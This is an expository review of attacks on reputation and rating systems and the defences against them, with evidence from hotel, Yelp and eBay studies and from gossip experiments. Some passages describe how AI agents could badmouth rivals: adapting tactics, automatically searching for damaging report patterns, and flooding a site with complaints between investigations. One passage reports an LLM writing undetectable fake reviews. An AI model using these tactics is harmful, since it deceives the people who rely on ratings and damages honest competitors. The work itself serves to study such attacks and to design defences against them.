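Zhang compared the three defences in a market of 90 buyers and six sellers over 60 days, with liars making up between 20% and 80% of the buyers. Two sellers never cheated, two cheated a quarter of the time and two cheated half the time. The personalised approach identified liars best at every share, followed by TRAVOS. The filter was about as good as guessing when half the buyers lied, and much worse when most of them did. TRAVOS did worst in the first ten days, when buyers had little experience of their own.

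The comparison favours the personalised approach, which Zhang helped design. Zhang set the weight of private evidence to whatever worked best, so when most buyers lied, the honest ones ignored public opinion entirely, which real buyers wouldn't know to do. Zhang also left for later work the case of raters who lie about only some sellers, although a company that wants to bring down one rival would probably do that.

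### Learning which witnesses deceive

Yu and Singh (2003), in *Detecting Deception in Reputation Management*, studied agents with no central registry, which find witnesses by asking their acquaintances for referrals. Each agent gives every witness a weight of 1 at the start. After dealing with a target, it multiplies the weight of each witness who gave a rating by

1 − d/2

where d is the difference between the witness's rating and the agent's own. A witness that gives 0.1 to a target that deserves 0.9 keeps 60% of its weight, and after four such lies it has 13% left. A witness that shades its ratings slightly, giving 0.8 instead of 0.9, still has 81% after four.

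The simulation had 100 agents, 30 of them deceptive. Ten reported the opposite of the truth, ten gave ratings slightly above the truth and ten gave ratings slightly below it. The average error in predicted ratings fell from 0.31 to below 0.05 after 8,000 rounds, or about 80 queries per agent. The agents that reported the opposite of the truth had lost about four fifths of their weight after 5,000 rounds.

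Weights never rise here, so a slanderer can't increase its influence by being honest for a while. It doesn't need to, because a new account starts with full weight. Yu and Singh assumed that witnesses behave consistently, and their agents had no way to change names. If a slanderer could take a new name after each lie, every lie would carry full weight.

### Lying majorities, new accounts and patient liars

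In *Robustness of Trust Models and Combinations for Handling Unfair Ratings*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2012) tested the effect of combining such tactics. Their simulated market had 20 buyers and 20 sellers and ran for 100 days. Two large sellers, one honest and one dishonest, competed for half of all purchases. The liars worked for the dishonest seller, praising it and badmouthing its honest rival.

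There were either 6 liars and 14 honest buyers or the reverse. The 14 liars stand for an attacker with many Sybil identities. In each case the liars did one of three things:

- lied constantly;
- rated the smaller sellers honestly to build up trust, then started lying;
- filed one false report per account and opened a new account the next day.

The table gives averages over 50 runs. A value of 1 means honest buyers always chose the honest seller over the cheat, 0 means the two sold equally, and −1 means honest buyers always chose the cheat. Some values slightly exceed 1 because the number of purchases varies by chance. The fourth defence, iCLUB, groups raters by similarity and trusts those whose ratings resemble the buyer's own.

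| Attack | Whitby filter | TRAVOS | Personalised | iCLUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 liars, constant | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 6 liars, honest at first | 0.87 | 0.88 | 1.01 | 0.98 |
| 6 liars, new accounts daily | −0.48 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.81 |
| 14 liars, constant | −0.98 | 0.66 | 0.84 | −0.09 |
| 14 liars, honest at first | −0.63 | −0.60 | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| 14 liars, new accounts daily | −0.60 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.16 |

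Every defence failed against 14 liars who opened new accounts each day. The filter failed against new accounts even when only 6 buyers lied. The honest seller led until about day 45, but by then the honest buyers had filed so many consistent reports that their ranges were very narrow, so the filter started dropping those buyers and kept the liars' one-day accounts, much as it dropped A's loyal client.

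TRAVOS and the personalised approach failed because they could hardly discount an account with only one report. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with 14 liars whose reports carry a weight of 0.4 and 6 honest raters whose reports carry 0.6. If each files one report, the honest seller's score is

(6 × 0.6 + 1)/(14 × 0.4 + 6 × 0.6 + 2) = 0.41

and the cheat's is 0.59. The buyers have correctly identified every liar as less trustworthy, but the liars still win because there are more of them.

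To fix this, the researchers discarded every rater whose trust was below 0.5 and then applied a filter to the rest. In the example, only the six honest raters remain and the honest seller's score rises to 7/8. The personalised approach with the Whitby filter scored at least 0.87 against each of the six attacks. TRAVOS with the same filter still scored −0.57 against 14 liars who were honest at first, because their trust ended up slightly above 0.5.

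That exception suggests that an attacker who knows the cutoff could beat the remedy by filing enough honest reports to stay above it. Honest buyers in the simulated market also had more evidence than they would normally have, because they made half of their purchases at random from the 18 smaller sellers, including those that the liars had condemned, and so kept finding out who was lying. Buyers who avoided sellers with bad reports would learn this more slowly.

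### Searching for attacks automatically

In all these studies, researchers chose the attacks. In *Identifying Vulnerabilities in Trust and Reputation Systems*, Güneş, Tran-Thanh and Norman (2019) instead used a program to search for damaging attacks. The attacker in their model is a service provider that wants to rise in one relying agent's ranking. It controls some of the witnesses and can add a fixed number of false reports. The program tries different ways of distributing these reports.

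In a small example with five providers, the attacker ranks third with a score of 0.62, behind two providers with 0.63 and 0.72. It has five false reports. The program uses one to praise the attacker and four to badmouth its rivals, with one against the provider in second place and three against the leader. The attacker then ranks first with 0.63, while the former leader has 0.62.

The main experiments had 20 providers and 20 witnesses, two of them under the attacker's control. Although the program sampled only 1% of the possible attacks in each of 3,000 simulated cases, it raised the attacker by at least two places on average against every scoring rule tested, including TRAVOS and a version of the beta score. For every rule, the most effective attacks usually combined reports about the attacker with reports about other providers, followed by self-praise alone. This agrees with the arithmetic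 for A and B, where a mixture of lies was often most efficient.

The search probably understates what badmouthing could do, because each witness the attacker controlled could report on only one provider. If the attacker used one witness to praise itself, it could slander at most one rival.

Several of the defences did worse than a plain average of all reports. TRAVOS and EigenTrust, a rule that passes trust along from agent to agent, were the most vulnerable. Two witnesses out of 20 can shift a plain average only by a limited amount, but a defence that learns whom to trust gives some witnesses more influence, which an attacker may be able to exploit. Güneş and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the rule and sees all the evidence, so their results are a worst case.

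### Acting before the news spreads

Every defence that relies on a rater's record takes time to work. Sirur and Muller (2022), in *Properties of Reputation Lag Attack Strategies*, studied how much an attacker can gain from such delays. Their attacker cheats in its dealings rather than filing false reports, but a slanderer faces a similar timing problem.

The simulation has 400 users in a social network, who tell their contacts about the attacker's honest deals and its cheating. A user refuses to deal with the attacker once they know of five more cheats than honest deals. An attacker that only cheated would succeed five times in total if news spread instantly, and 2,000 times, or five times per user, if news didn't spread at all. In the simulation, the number of successful cheats depended mainly on how fast the attacker acted. It was about halfway between these limits when the attacker acted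 as often as all the users combined exchanged news.

Honest deals helped the attacker most when it made them before it began cheating. With 64 honest deals scattered among the cheats, it gained only about 64 extra cheats. If it instead made all 64 deals first and waited until everyone had heard about them before cheating, each deal could let it cheat every user one more time. The maximum is 400 × (64 + 5) = 27,600 cheats, and very fast attackers came close to it.

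A slanderer could likewise rate accurately at first, wait until others trust it, and then lie about a rival. The rival would lose business until the agents relying on the rating learned that it was false. Sirur and Muller doubt that an attacker could be thousands of times faster than everyone else where communication is fast, but consider it possible where people communicate over hours or days. An AI agent might have such an advantage in a marketplace that investigates complaints once a week, since it could file hundreds between investigations. Sirur and Muller suggest shortening the delay or limiting how often a party can act. Zhang and Cohen's rule of one report per period limits raters in this way, but it applies to each account, so an attacker could get around it with Sybil identities.

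### Inventive attackers and written complaints

Human attackers think of tactics that simple scripts leave out. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2013), in *A Fuzzy Logic Based Reputation Model Against Unfair Ratings*, used 13,084 attacks from a competition in which each player controlled 20 accounts and tried to lower one product's score. The other ratings came from 300 real users of a shopping site. With no defence, more than half of these badmouthing attacks lowered the product's score by 0.4 to 0.5 stars. According to the equation from Allouah and colleagues' mock shop, a product would lose many of its sales to AI buyers after even a quarter of that drop.

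An older defence reduced the average error to between 0.1 and 0.2 stars. But in every attack it left at least one user with an error of a full star or more, which was larger than any user's error with no defence. Liu and colleagues kept the average error below 0.1 stars in 99.85% of the attacks with their own method, which weights each rating by its age, the rater's similarity to the user and the number of products the rater has rated. The older defence did better against only five attacks, in all of which the players first rated other products honestly and then lied about the target.

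The failures in these studies should carry over to AI agents. A defence that can't handle 14 accounts that each lie once and disappear will fail whether a person, a script or a language model runs them. The successes are weaker evidence that a defence would stop AI agents. A scripted liar keeps using a tactic after the defence has caught it, but an AI agent told to bring down a rival could see that the rival's score hadn't changed and try something else. It could also run a search like the one by Güneş and colleagues, or use the worst-case attacks that Wang worked out.

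Simulations also can't show how many AI agents would lie, because the researcher chooses the share of liars. They usually leave out honest disagreement too. In Zhang and colleagues' market, an honest buyer always rates an honest seller as good, whereas two careful clients might disagree about whether a translation is good.

The largest omission in these simulations, when applied to AI agents, is language. The lying raters send only numbers, which a defence can only count or weigh, so the simulations provide no evidence about the effect of written complaints. Researchers have to test that with real language models. The simulated sellers also can't reply to a complaint, as the target of a written one might.

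Selective reports also pass through these defences easily. If a rival's agent reports only the one late translation out of 40, the Whitby filter keeps the complaint as long as A's score is below 0.9. TRAVOS might eventually discount the rater if it keeps complaining about sellers who then perform well, even though it has never filed a false report.

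## Evidence of badmouthing in human online markets

In a real market, unlike a simulation, only the people who write false reviews know which ones are false, and they try to make them look genuine. Economists have therefore looked for patterns that badmouthing between businesses would produce, such as extra bad reviews for businesses with a rival nearby.

Most fake reviews are probably favourable. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 finding by the UK Department for Business and Trade that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping sites was likely to be fake, and that most of these were positive. *Five Stars Only* (Osborne, 2026) describes a black market, often run through Facebook, in which sellers offer free products or commissions for five-star reviews on Amazon and Google. Researchers have studied fake complaints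 less, but there is good evidence of them in at least one trade.

### Hotels with a competitor next door

Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014) chose to study hotels in *Promotional Reviews* because a traveller who is put off one hotel may well book the one next door. Badmouthing makes less sense for books, since a reader may buy two on the same subject.

The researchers compared two travel sites rather than trying to tell which reviews were fake. Anyone could review a hotel on TripAdvisor, while Expedia accepted reviews only from customers who had booked at least one night at the hotel through the site in the previous six months. A hotel owner needed only an email address to post a false review on TripAdvisor, but would have had to pay for a room with a traceable credit card to post one on Expedia.

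Mayzlin and colleagues compared the gap between hotels' TripAdvisor and Expedia ratings for hotels with and without a competitor nearby. Comparing only the sites, or only the hotels, would not prove badmouthing, because the sites' users may differ and hotels in busy areas may really be worse. For example, if one- and two-star reviews make up 27% of the TripAdvisor reviews and 16% of the Expedia reviews for a hotel with a competitor nearby, the gap is 11 percentage points. If the gap is only 9 points for similar hotels with no competitor nearby, competitors may be responsible for the other 2 points.

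"Promotional Reviews: An Empirical Investigation of Online Review Manipulation" (Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier, 2014) compares hotel reviews on TripAdvisor, where anyone can post, with those on Expedia, where only customers who booked through the site can. The reviews were collected in October 2011 for 2,931 hotels in the 25th to 75th largest US cities, excluding Las Vegas. Having another hotel within half a kilometre raised a hotel's share of one- and two-star reviews on TripAdvisor, relative to Expedia, by 1.9 percentage points. Such reviews made up 25% of the average hotel's reviews on TripAdvisor.

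The effect depended on the type of neighbour. The table is calculated from the study's estimates for a hotel with one neighbour. The last column applies them to the average hotel, which had 120 TripAdvisor reviews.

| Neighbour | Extra one- and two-star reviews, in percentage points | Extra reviews out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Chain hotel, large owner | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Independent hotel, large owner | 2.2 | 2.6 |
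| Chain hotel, small owner | 3.0 | 3.6 |
| Independent hotel, small owner | 4.7 | 5.6 |

Mayzlin and colleagues had predicted this order. A false complaint benefits only the hotel next door to the victim, but if TripAdvisor catches the culprit, the whole company suffers, so an owner with 41 hotels has more to lose than an owner with one. After an executive at one Irish hotel solicited favourable reviews, TripAdvisor put a warning on that hotel's page and removed reviews of other hotels in the group.

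Six false one-star reviews out of 120 would lower an average of 3.6 stars to 3.47. In Allouah and colleagues' mock shop, a smaller drop of 0.1 stars reduced a product's sales to AI buyers by over a third.

Self-praise was about as common when measured by the same method. An independent hotel with a small owner had about seven more suspicious five-star reviews than a chain hotel with a large owner. Both figures are differences between kinds of hotel, so they exclude any faking that all hotels do equally, and the total number of fakes can't be calculated from this study.

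### Objections to the hotel evidence

The evidence is indirect, because nobody saw a hotel owner write a false review. Still, different tastes among TripAdvisor's and Expedia's users are unlikely to explain the pattern. TripAdvisor's users were harsher overall, with an average rating of 3.52 stars against 3.95 on Expedia, but the comparison cancels out general harshness. For taste to explain the result, TripAdvisor's users would have to dislike hotels near a small owner's hotel more than Expedia's users do, even though guests usually can't tell who owns the hotel they are staying in, let alone one nearby.

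A more serious problem is that the estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the 1.9-point effect runs from almost zero to 3.8. Without adjustments for hotel characteristics such as age, class and location, the effect falls to 1.2 points and is no longer statistically significant. The researchers find this reassuring, because the adjustments should have shrunk the effect if differences between hotels were the real cause. That is a fair argument, but without the adjustments the extra effect of an independent neighbour falls from 1.7 points to 0.2. The difference between large and small owners depends less on the adjustments, at 2.5 points with them and 3.1 without.

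The researchers also looked at TripAdvisor accounts that had posted only one review, because a single-use account is the easiest way to post a fake. The evidence was weaker for these reviews than for all reviews together. TripAdvisor may have deleted some of them after hotels complained, or careful fakers may have used older accounts. Some of the effects were also smaller when the researchers replaced Expedia with Orbitz, another booking site.

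### Reviews that Yelp filters out

In *Fake It Till You Make It*, Luca and Zervas (2016) studied which restaurants received fake reviews on Yelp, a site where people review local businesses. Yelp's software filters out reviews that look suspicious, and they treated these as a stand-in for fakes.

Yelp had filtered out about 16% of restaurant reviews, and these were more extreme than the rest, both positive and negative. Restaurants seemed more likely to fake praise for themselves when they had few reviews or had recently received bad ones, and chains seemed less likely to do so. When a restaurant faced more competition, it became more likely to receive unfavourable reviews that Yelp filtered out.

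The filter is the weak point because it surely removes some honest reviews, perhaps from people who open an account only because a meal made them angry, and misses convincing fakes. These errors would produce a false result only if they varied with competition. That could happen if a new restaurant attracts many first-time reviewers who also review its neighbours.

Luca and Zervas checked their results against businesses that Yelp had caught soliciting fake reviews in a sting operation, and found similar incentives. But those businesses were buying reviews of themselves, so the sting is better evidence of self-praise than of restaurants badmouthing each other.

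Errors in Yelp's filter could explain the Yelp result, and differences in taste between travel sites could explain the gap between TripAdvisor and Expedia, but neither could explain both. Since both studies found more suspicious complaints where there was more local competition, it is likely that some businesses do badmouth their rivals. They probably do so on a modest scale, because even the most exposed hotels in the table had only about one suspicious complaint for every 20 reviews.

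### Retaliation on eBay

Customers rate businesses on TripAdvisor and Yelp, but buyers and sellers on eBay rated each other, which led to a different kind of false report.

A buyer on eBay pays first and trusts the seller to send the item as described. If the item is broken, the buyer can leave a negative rating. Until 2007 eBay published each rating immediately, so the seller could see it and give the buyer a negative rating in return. A seller who did this to a buyer who had paid promptly was badmouthing that buyer.

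In *Engineering Trust*, Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2013) studied the problem while advising eBay, using about 700,000 transactions from seven countries. Buyer and seller both left ratings in 64% of transactions, compared with the 49% expected if they had decided independently. When both left bad ratings, the seller's came second more than 85% of the time. Sellers typically took less than a day to answer a bad rating with a bad one, compared with about three days to rate a buyer who had left a good one.

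The chance of retaliation can be estimated from Bolton and colleagues' counts. In 4,924 transactions both sides left a problematic rating, meaning one that was negative, neutral or later withdrawn. In another 3,239 only the buyer left one, and in most of these the buyer had waited for the seller's good rating before complaining. Among buyers who complained first and received a rating in return, at least four in five got a problematic one. Some may have deserved it, for instance for being slow to pay. But when buyers left a good rating, sellers gave a problematic one less than once in a thousand times.

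Some sellers probably retaliated out of anger. Retaliation might also have discouraged later buyers from complaining, because they could see it in the seller's history. A negative rating also gave the seller something to bargain with, because eBay would remove both ratings if both parties agreed.

### Why fear of retaliation produces selective reports

A complaint mainly helps other people by warning them about a bad seller, but only the buyer who files it faces retaliation. On eBay, retaliation could do substantial harm because about 65% of members both bought and sold, and their scores combined the ratings from both roles. A bad rating received as a buyer could therefore drive away customers when that member later sold something. Satisfied buyers had an incentive to praise sellers, who usually praised them in return.

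Buyers reported good transactions and kept quiet about bad ones. Bolton and colleagues cite an estimate by Dellarocas and Charles Wood that buyers were at least mildly dissatisfied with 21% of transactions, although only 1% to 2% of the ratings buyers left were problematic.

Suppose a seller completes 100 sales and 21 of the buyers are dissatisfied. If everyone reports honestly, the seller's beta score is 80/102 = 0.784. If 55 of the satisfied buyers report and only one of the dissatisfied buyers does, the score is 56/58 = 0.966. Every report is true, but the record is misleading because most of the negative reports are missing. This raises the seller's score, whereas a rival's selective reports would lower it.

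The silence of dissatisfied buyers also makes badmouthing more effective. On eBay, 80.5% of members had more than 99% positive ratings. A seller with 60 good ratings and no bad ones would fall to 98.4% after a single false complaint and rank below four fifths of members. If dissatisfied buyers had spoken up, scores would have been more spread out and one complaint would have lowered a seller's rank less.

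Retaliation does little to stop deliberate slander. An honest buyer with years of good ratings puts them at risk by complaining, but a rival who opens an account just to file one complaint has nothing to lose. A system that allows retaliation may therefore deter honest complaints but not false ones.

### How marketplaces made complaints safer

One solution is to hide both ratings until both parties have submitted theirs or the deadline has passed. Buyers on MercadoLivre, a Brazilian marketplace with such a "blind" system, left problematic ratings 18.7% of the time, far more often than buyers on eBay's other sites, including the US site, where the rate was 1.4%. Part of the difference may come from Brazilian customs or postal services. After RentACoder, a site for hiring programmers, switched to blind ratings in 2005, the correlation between the two sides' ratings of each other fell from 0.62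 to 0.21, although the average rating hardly changed.

Bolton and colleagues also tested two alternatives to eBay's old rules in a laboratory market, where buyers bid in auctions and sellers then chose what quality to deliver. Under the old rules, a seller with a feedback score of 10 had about a 50% chance of delivering high quality. The chance rose to about 80% both with blind ratings and with a system that kept the old ratings but let buyers add a second rating that sellers couldn't answer. Adding the second rating increased the total gains from trade by 27%. Blind ratings increased them by 16%, but that increase could have been due to chance.

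In spring 2007 eBay introduced its second rating system, which let buyers rate sellers from one to five stars on four points, such as the accuracy of the description. The site showed only averages, and only after ten ratings, so a seller couldn't tell who had given a low one. Most sellers still had a perfect record on the old ratings, but very few averaged five stars on the new ones.

In May 2008 eBay stopped sellers from leaving negative or neutral ratings for buyers. Tobias Klein, Christian Lambertz and Konrad Stahl later found that buyers' satisfaction rose after this change, while sellers left the market no faster than before. They concluded that sellers had begun to treat buyers better.

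These changes protect false complaints as well as true ones. Bolton and colleagues had heard of buyers who made unfounded complaints or blackmailed sellers by threatening a bad rating, though they judged buyer misconduct to be a much smaller problem than seller misconduct. If a rival poses as a buyer, anonymity makes the rival harder to identify, and the seller can no longer warn others with a bad rating.

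### Negative reviews written by machines

The hotel and restaurant studies date from before language models could write convincing reviews. In a 2025 experiment, Meng and colleagues showed 25 real Amazon reviews and 25 fakes written by OpenAI's o1 model to 288 people in the UK. The researchers had told the model to include occasional typos, slang and memories of using the product. Participants judged 50.8% of the reviews correctly, about the same as guessing, and recognised only 36% of the fakes.

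Participants missed fake complaints more often than fake praise. The correlation between a fake review's star rating and the share of participants who recognised it as fake was 0.75. They seemed to distrust glowing reviews, including real ones, and to believe critical ones. The sample had only 25 fakes, most of them favourable, so the result depends on a handful of negative reviews. It still suggests that someone who posts false criticism has an advantage over a business that posts fake praise of itself.

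Meng and colleagues gave the same task to seven language models from early 2025. The models labeled nearly every review real and caught only about 9% of the fakes. They missed longer fakes more often, and they had more trouble with positive fakes than with negative ones, whereas people had more trouble with negative ones. Current models may be better at detecting fakes, but they can also write more convincing ones.

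The experiment tested whether readers can recognise machine writing, not whether they can recognise a false review. A review's authorship doesn't settle whether it is true, since a customer may ask a chatbot to write up a real complaint and a rival may write a lie by hand. Where AI agents write all the reports, even a perfect detector of machine writing would not help detect badmouthing.

Cheap writing should also increase the number of fakes. In the mathematical model behind the hotel study, a business's best amount of badmouthing is

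p/(2γt)

where p is its price and t measures how strongly customers prefer one business to the other for reasons unrelated to quality. The remaining term, γ, determines how quickly the cost of badmouthing rises as the business does more of it. If γ falls by half, the amount of badmouthing doubles. Mayzlin and colleagues give two reasons for this rising cost. Each additional fake increases the risk of getting caught, and the thirtieth review is harder to write than the first because it mustn't sound like the other 29. A language model can write 30 reviews in 30 different styles almost for free, so the second reason has largely gone. The penalties for getting caught remain.

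### What verified purchase achieves

Meng and colleagues conclude that review systems need reliable proof of purchase, because readers can't tell from the text which reviews are fake. The hotel study also relies on proof of purchase. It uses Expedia reviews as its benchmark because Expedia requires a booking, which makes its reviews hard to fake.

Requiring proof of purchase works mainly by making false reviews more expensive. Mayzlin and colleagues found people advertising online that they would write positive or negative hotel reviews for $5 each, so six complaints about a neighbouring hotel would cost $30. If each complaint required a $100 booking, the six would cost $600 more, and most of that money would go to the hotel under attack. Ballot stuffing is much cheaper under the same rule, because a hotel that pays for fake stays in its own empty rooms gets the money back, minus the booking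 site's commission. Proof of purchase therefore discourages badmouthing more than it discourages ballot stuffing, which may offset the advantage badmouthing has when a rival's score is high.

The drawback of requiring a booking is that fewer people leave reviews. The average hotel in the study had 42 reviews on Expedia and 120 on TripAdvisor. With 42 reviews, two false complaints lower the average about as much as six do with 120. The attacker would then need only two bookings, which cost about $200. That is still much more than $30, but only a third of what six bookings would cost. Some sites, including Amazon and Orbitz, compromise by accepting all reviews and marking those from verified buyers. They must then decide how much the unmarked reviews should count towards the score.

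Proof of purchase shows only that a transaction took place. eBay had required a transaction for every rating since about 2000, but its buyers were still too afraid to complain. The requirement also can't stop a competitor from buying something and lying about it, or a real customer from filing a selective report.

Markets in which AI agents hire and rate each other would have much in common with these human markets. A rater could be a competitor, and an agent that depends on its own rating would have a reason not to criticise agents that can rate it in return. Like the small hotel owners, operators that can cheaply replace an agent's identity would have little to lose if someone exposed them. However, the services could be much cheaper. If an agent translates a page for ten cents, six verified complaints cost sixty cents, so a rule that ties ratings to payments would deter slander only where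 jobs are expensive.

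## What studies of human gossip and adolescent exclusion found

A hotel owner who posts a false review of a competitor is writing for strangers, but people also badmouth classmates and teammates. Researchers have studied this in schools and in laboratory games where players send each other messages about third parties. The games have an advantage over the market studies because the computer records what each player did and what others said about it, so researchers know which reports are false.

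### How psychologists measure relational aggression

For a long time, psychologists measured children's aggression mainly by acts such as hitting and shoving, and by that measure boys were much more aggressive than girls. Nicki Crick and Jennifer Grotpeter suspected that the usual questions missed rumours and exclusion, and in 1995 they coined the term relational aggression for these behaviours, as *A gender balanced approach to the study of peer victimization and aggression* (2015) recounts.

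Crick and Grotpeter's 1995 study covered 491 American children in the third to sixth grades, aged about 8 to 12. Each child got a list of classmates and named up to three who fitted each of several descriptions. Some described open aggression, such as hitting, and others described relational aggression, such as keeping people out of a group of friends when angry with them. The researchers counted the nominations each child received, adjusted for differences between classrooms, and labelled a child aggressive if the score was more than one standard deviation above average.

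| Type of aggression | Boys | Girls |
|---|---|---|
| Open only | 15.6% | 0.4% |
| Relational only | 2.0% | 17.4% |
| Both | 9.4% | 3.8% |

When relational aggression was included, fairly similar shares of boys (27%) and girls (about 22%) were aggressive. Relationally aggressive children were lonelier than others, and their classmates disliked them more.

The main argument for peer nomination is that classmates see a lot that teachers miss. But a nomination is a witness report and, like a marketplace rating, it can be false. If a group of friends tells everyone that a certain girl spreads rumours, classmates may nominate her for it even if she doesn't.

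Later researchers therefore added other sources. *A gender balanced approach* combined teachers' reports on young children with direct observation. It distinguished proactive relational aggression, which a child uses to get something, from reactive relational aggression, which is an angry response. Children whose teachers reported more proactive aggression became targets less often over time, while those with more reactive aggression became targets more often. Proactive aggression may protect the child who uses it, although this correlation can't prove that.

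### The small difference between girls and boys

Many people took the 1995 figures to mean that relational aggression is a girls' behaviour. *Girls, Aggressive?*, an advice article for parents, discusses it almost entirely as a problem among girls.

In 2008 Noel Card and colleagues combined 148 studies of about 73,500 children and adolescents. They used the broader term "indirect aggression", which includes relational aggression. Girls scored higher on it, but the correlation with sex was only about 0.03. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen girl would outscore a randomly chosen boy about 52% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. For direct aggression the correlation was 0.29, and a boy would outscore a girl about 67% of the time.

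Crick and Grotpeter's table also supports a smaller sex difference in relational aggression than people usually infer from it. The striking figures, 17.4% of girls and 2.0% of boys, leave out children who were high in both relational and open aggression, most of whom were boys. Including them raises the figures to 21.2% of girls and 11.4% of boys. That is still a clear difference, but the ratio falls from nearly nine to less than two. The belief in a larger difference may persist because girls show so little open aggression that most of their aggression is relational.

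Card and colleagues also found that direct and indirect aggression usually go together, with a correlation of 0.76. After they separated the two statistically, direct aggression went with conduct problems and poor relations with peers, while indirect aggression went with anxiety, depression and more helpful behaviour. The link to helpful behaviour makes sense because children need allies to turn a group against someone, and those who are never kind to anyone have few.

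### Gossip as a warning

Researchers on cooperation have a more favourable view of talking behind people's backs. They define gossip broadly. In *Gossip and reputation in everyday life*, it means a sender telling a receiver about a target who is absent or unaware of what is said, and it can be praise or blame, true or false. True gossip makes indirect reciprocity possible, in which people help those who are known to have helped others. *Gossip as an effective and low cost form of punishment* adds that gossip polices a group by warning members about someone who has behaved badly and by deterring people who don't want to be talked about.

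Sommerfeld, Krambeck and colleagues (2007), in *Gossip as an alternative for direct observation in games of indirect reciprocity*, tested how gossip affects giving in 14 groups of nine students. In each round, a donor decided whether to give money to a partner. Donors sometimes saw how generous the partner had been to others, and sometimes saw gossip about the partner from another player. Bownds (2007), in *facts are no match for gossip*, reproduces two of the gossip notes, which translate as "generous player" and "nasty miser". Most of the gossip was accurate, and donors gave more to partners whom others had praised.

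In some rounds donors saw both the partner's record and gossip about it. The gossip added no facts but still changed donors' decisions. Some rewarded consistently mean partners because of a kind comment, and some refused generous partners because of a nasty one. Sommerfeld thought that people might be adapted to listen to others. Donors may also have had a more sensible reason, since their own decisions went on record and they could learn from gossip how other players might judge a gift to this partner. Either way, showing people the full record does not stop a false complaint from influencing them.

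### Gossip with the power to exclude

Feinberg, Willer and Schultz (2014), in *Gossip and Ostracism Promote Cooperation in Groups*, studied what happens when people can act on gossip by excluding someone. The 216 participants played in groups of four. In each round, a player received 10 points and chose how many to put into a common fund, which the computer doubled and divided equally. A player therefore got back only half a point for each point contributed, so a selfish player would contribute nothing and share in what the others gave. Players changed groups after every round and never met the same person twice within a game.

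Everyone played three versions of the game, with six rounds each. In the basic version, which had no messages, players contributed an average of 17.5 points out of a possible 60. In the gossip version, each player could send a note about one group member to that person's next partners, and contributions averaged 29.8. In the third version, players who had read the notes could also vote to exclude someone. Two votes excluded a player, who then earned nothing that round. Contributions averaged 42.9, even though the researchers counted excluded players as giving zero. Contributions also rose from round to round in this version, while they fell in the other two.

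Players took more than 80% of their opportunities to gossip and wrote mostly about people who had given little. Each additional negative note more than tripled the odds that the next group would exclude the person it described. No group excluded its most generous member. Players who returned after an exclusion gave an average of 2.9 points more than before it, while other players' contributions rose by 0.3 over the same period.

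This looks like excellent news for gossip, but the rules gave players no reason to lie. Nobody would meet the target again, and nobody gained if another player was shut out. The rules also show what a successful lie would have cost. When a group excluded someone, the computer multiplied the fund by 1.5 instead of 2. Suppose three players give all 10 points:

- If the fourth gives nothing, the fund pays everyone 30 × 2 / 4 = 15 points, and the free rider has 25 in all.
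- If the three exclude the fourth, each gets 30 × 1.5 / 3 = 15 points.
- If the fourth also gives 10, each gets 40 × 2 / 4 = 20 points.

The other three therefore lost nothing by excluding a free rider. If they had excluded a generous player because of a false note, each of them would have lost 5 points and the target would have lost 20. Voters who trusted the notes were right to in this game, but they would have had no protection against false notes if senders had been competing with the people they wrote about.

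### What people told their competitors

The closest human test of badmouthing is *Truth, Lies, and Gossip* by Peters and Fonseca (2020), in which some of the people passing on gossip had a reason to lie. The researchers divided 320 people into groups of eight investors and eight agents, who played 20 rounds of a trust game. In each round, an investor had 10 tokens and chose how many to send to an agent, who received three times that number and decided how many to return. The investor broke even if the agent returned a third of the tokens received, and Peters and Fonseca called agents who returned at least that much trustworthy.

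The investor then told the agent's next investor how many tokens had been sent and how many the agent had returned. The true numbers stayed on the screen while the investor wrote, so false numbers can rarely have been mistakes.

Every player was either red or blue. In half the groups, the red investors competed with the blue investors, and each investor on the side that earned more in total won a bonus of 5 Australian dollars. In the other groups, colour did not affect pay. The last column of the table shows how many more tokens investors sent when a message reported that the agent had returned half the tokens rather than none.

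| Sender and receiver | Share of messages that were lies | Extra tokens sent |
|---|---|---|
| No competition | 19–21% | 5.17 |
| Competition, same colour | 20% | 3.39 |
| Competition, different colour | 43% | 1.71 |

Players lied to rivals about twice as often as to teammates. But 57% of messages to rivals were still true, even though players were anonymous and an accurate message helped the other side win. One in five messages was false even where nobody had anything to gain.

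Some of those lies were exaggerations. One investor described sending 5 tokens and getting 3 back, but telling teammates that 10 were sent and none returned, to make sure they gave the agent nothing. Other lies, which Peters and Fonseca call misrepresentations, reversed the truth by making a fair agent look like a cheat or a cheat look fair. Investors sent more misrepresentations to rivals, and those who explained them said they wanted to harm the recipient.

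Exaggeration sometimes helped. In groups without competition, investors who read exaggerated messages rewarded fair agents and punished unfair ones more strongly than investors who read the truth. An exaggerated complaint is still badmouthing, but it leads the reader towards roughly the right decision, unlike a misrepresentation, which leads to the wrong one.

Of the 3,200 messages in the experiment, 828 were lies. At least 507 made the agent look worse and 281 made the agent look better. Investors preferred negative lies even without competition, perhaps because many were angry. *Will Any Gossip Do?* (Fonseca and Peters, 2017) traced most of the inaccurate gossip in an earlier experiment to a desire to punish untrustworthy players.

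In 316 of the lies, the investor had sent the agent nothing but described a deal anyway, typically claiming to have sent about eight tokens. In 166 of these cases, the investor claimed that the agent had kept all the tokens. A rule like Expedia's would have blocked these 316 lies but none of the other 512.

### The cost to the people they lied about

Fair agents earned less after a misrepresentation than after a true report, while unfair agents earned more. But investors as a whole trusted agents about as much with competition as without it, and agents returned a similar share of the tokens they received (34% with competition and 37% without). Peters and Fonseca conclude that gossip can still work despite quite a lot of lying.

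That is a fair conclusion about the group, but the average doesn't show individual agents' losses. The agents also didn't know that investors were competing and never saw the messages. In other experiments, participants quickly took advantage once researchers told them that investors were paying little attention to gossip. If the agents had known that honest dealing might still earn them a bad report, they might have returned less.

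The experiment also differs from badmouthing in a marketplace because the competitor was the reader of the message, not the agent it described, and investors gained nothing directly from the agent's losses. The results show that many people will give a false bad report for the chance of a small prize, but not how often they would do it to ruin the person they are describing.

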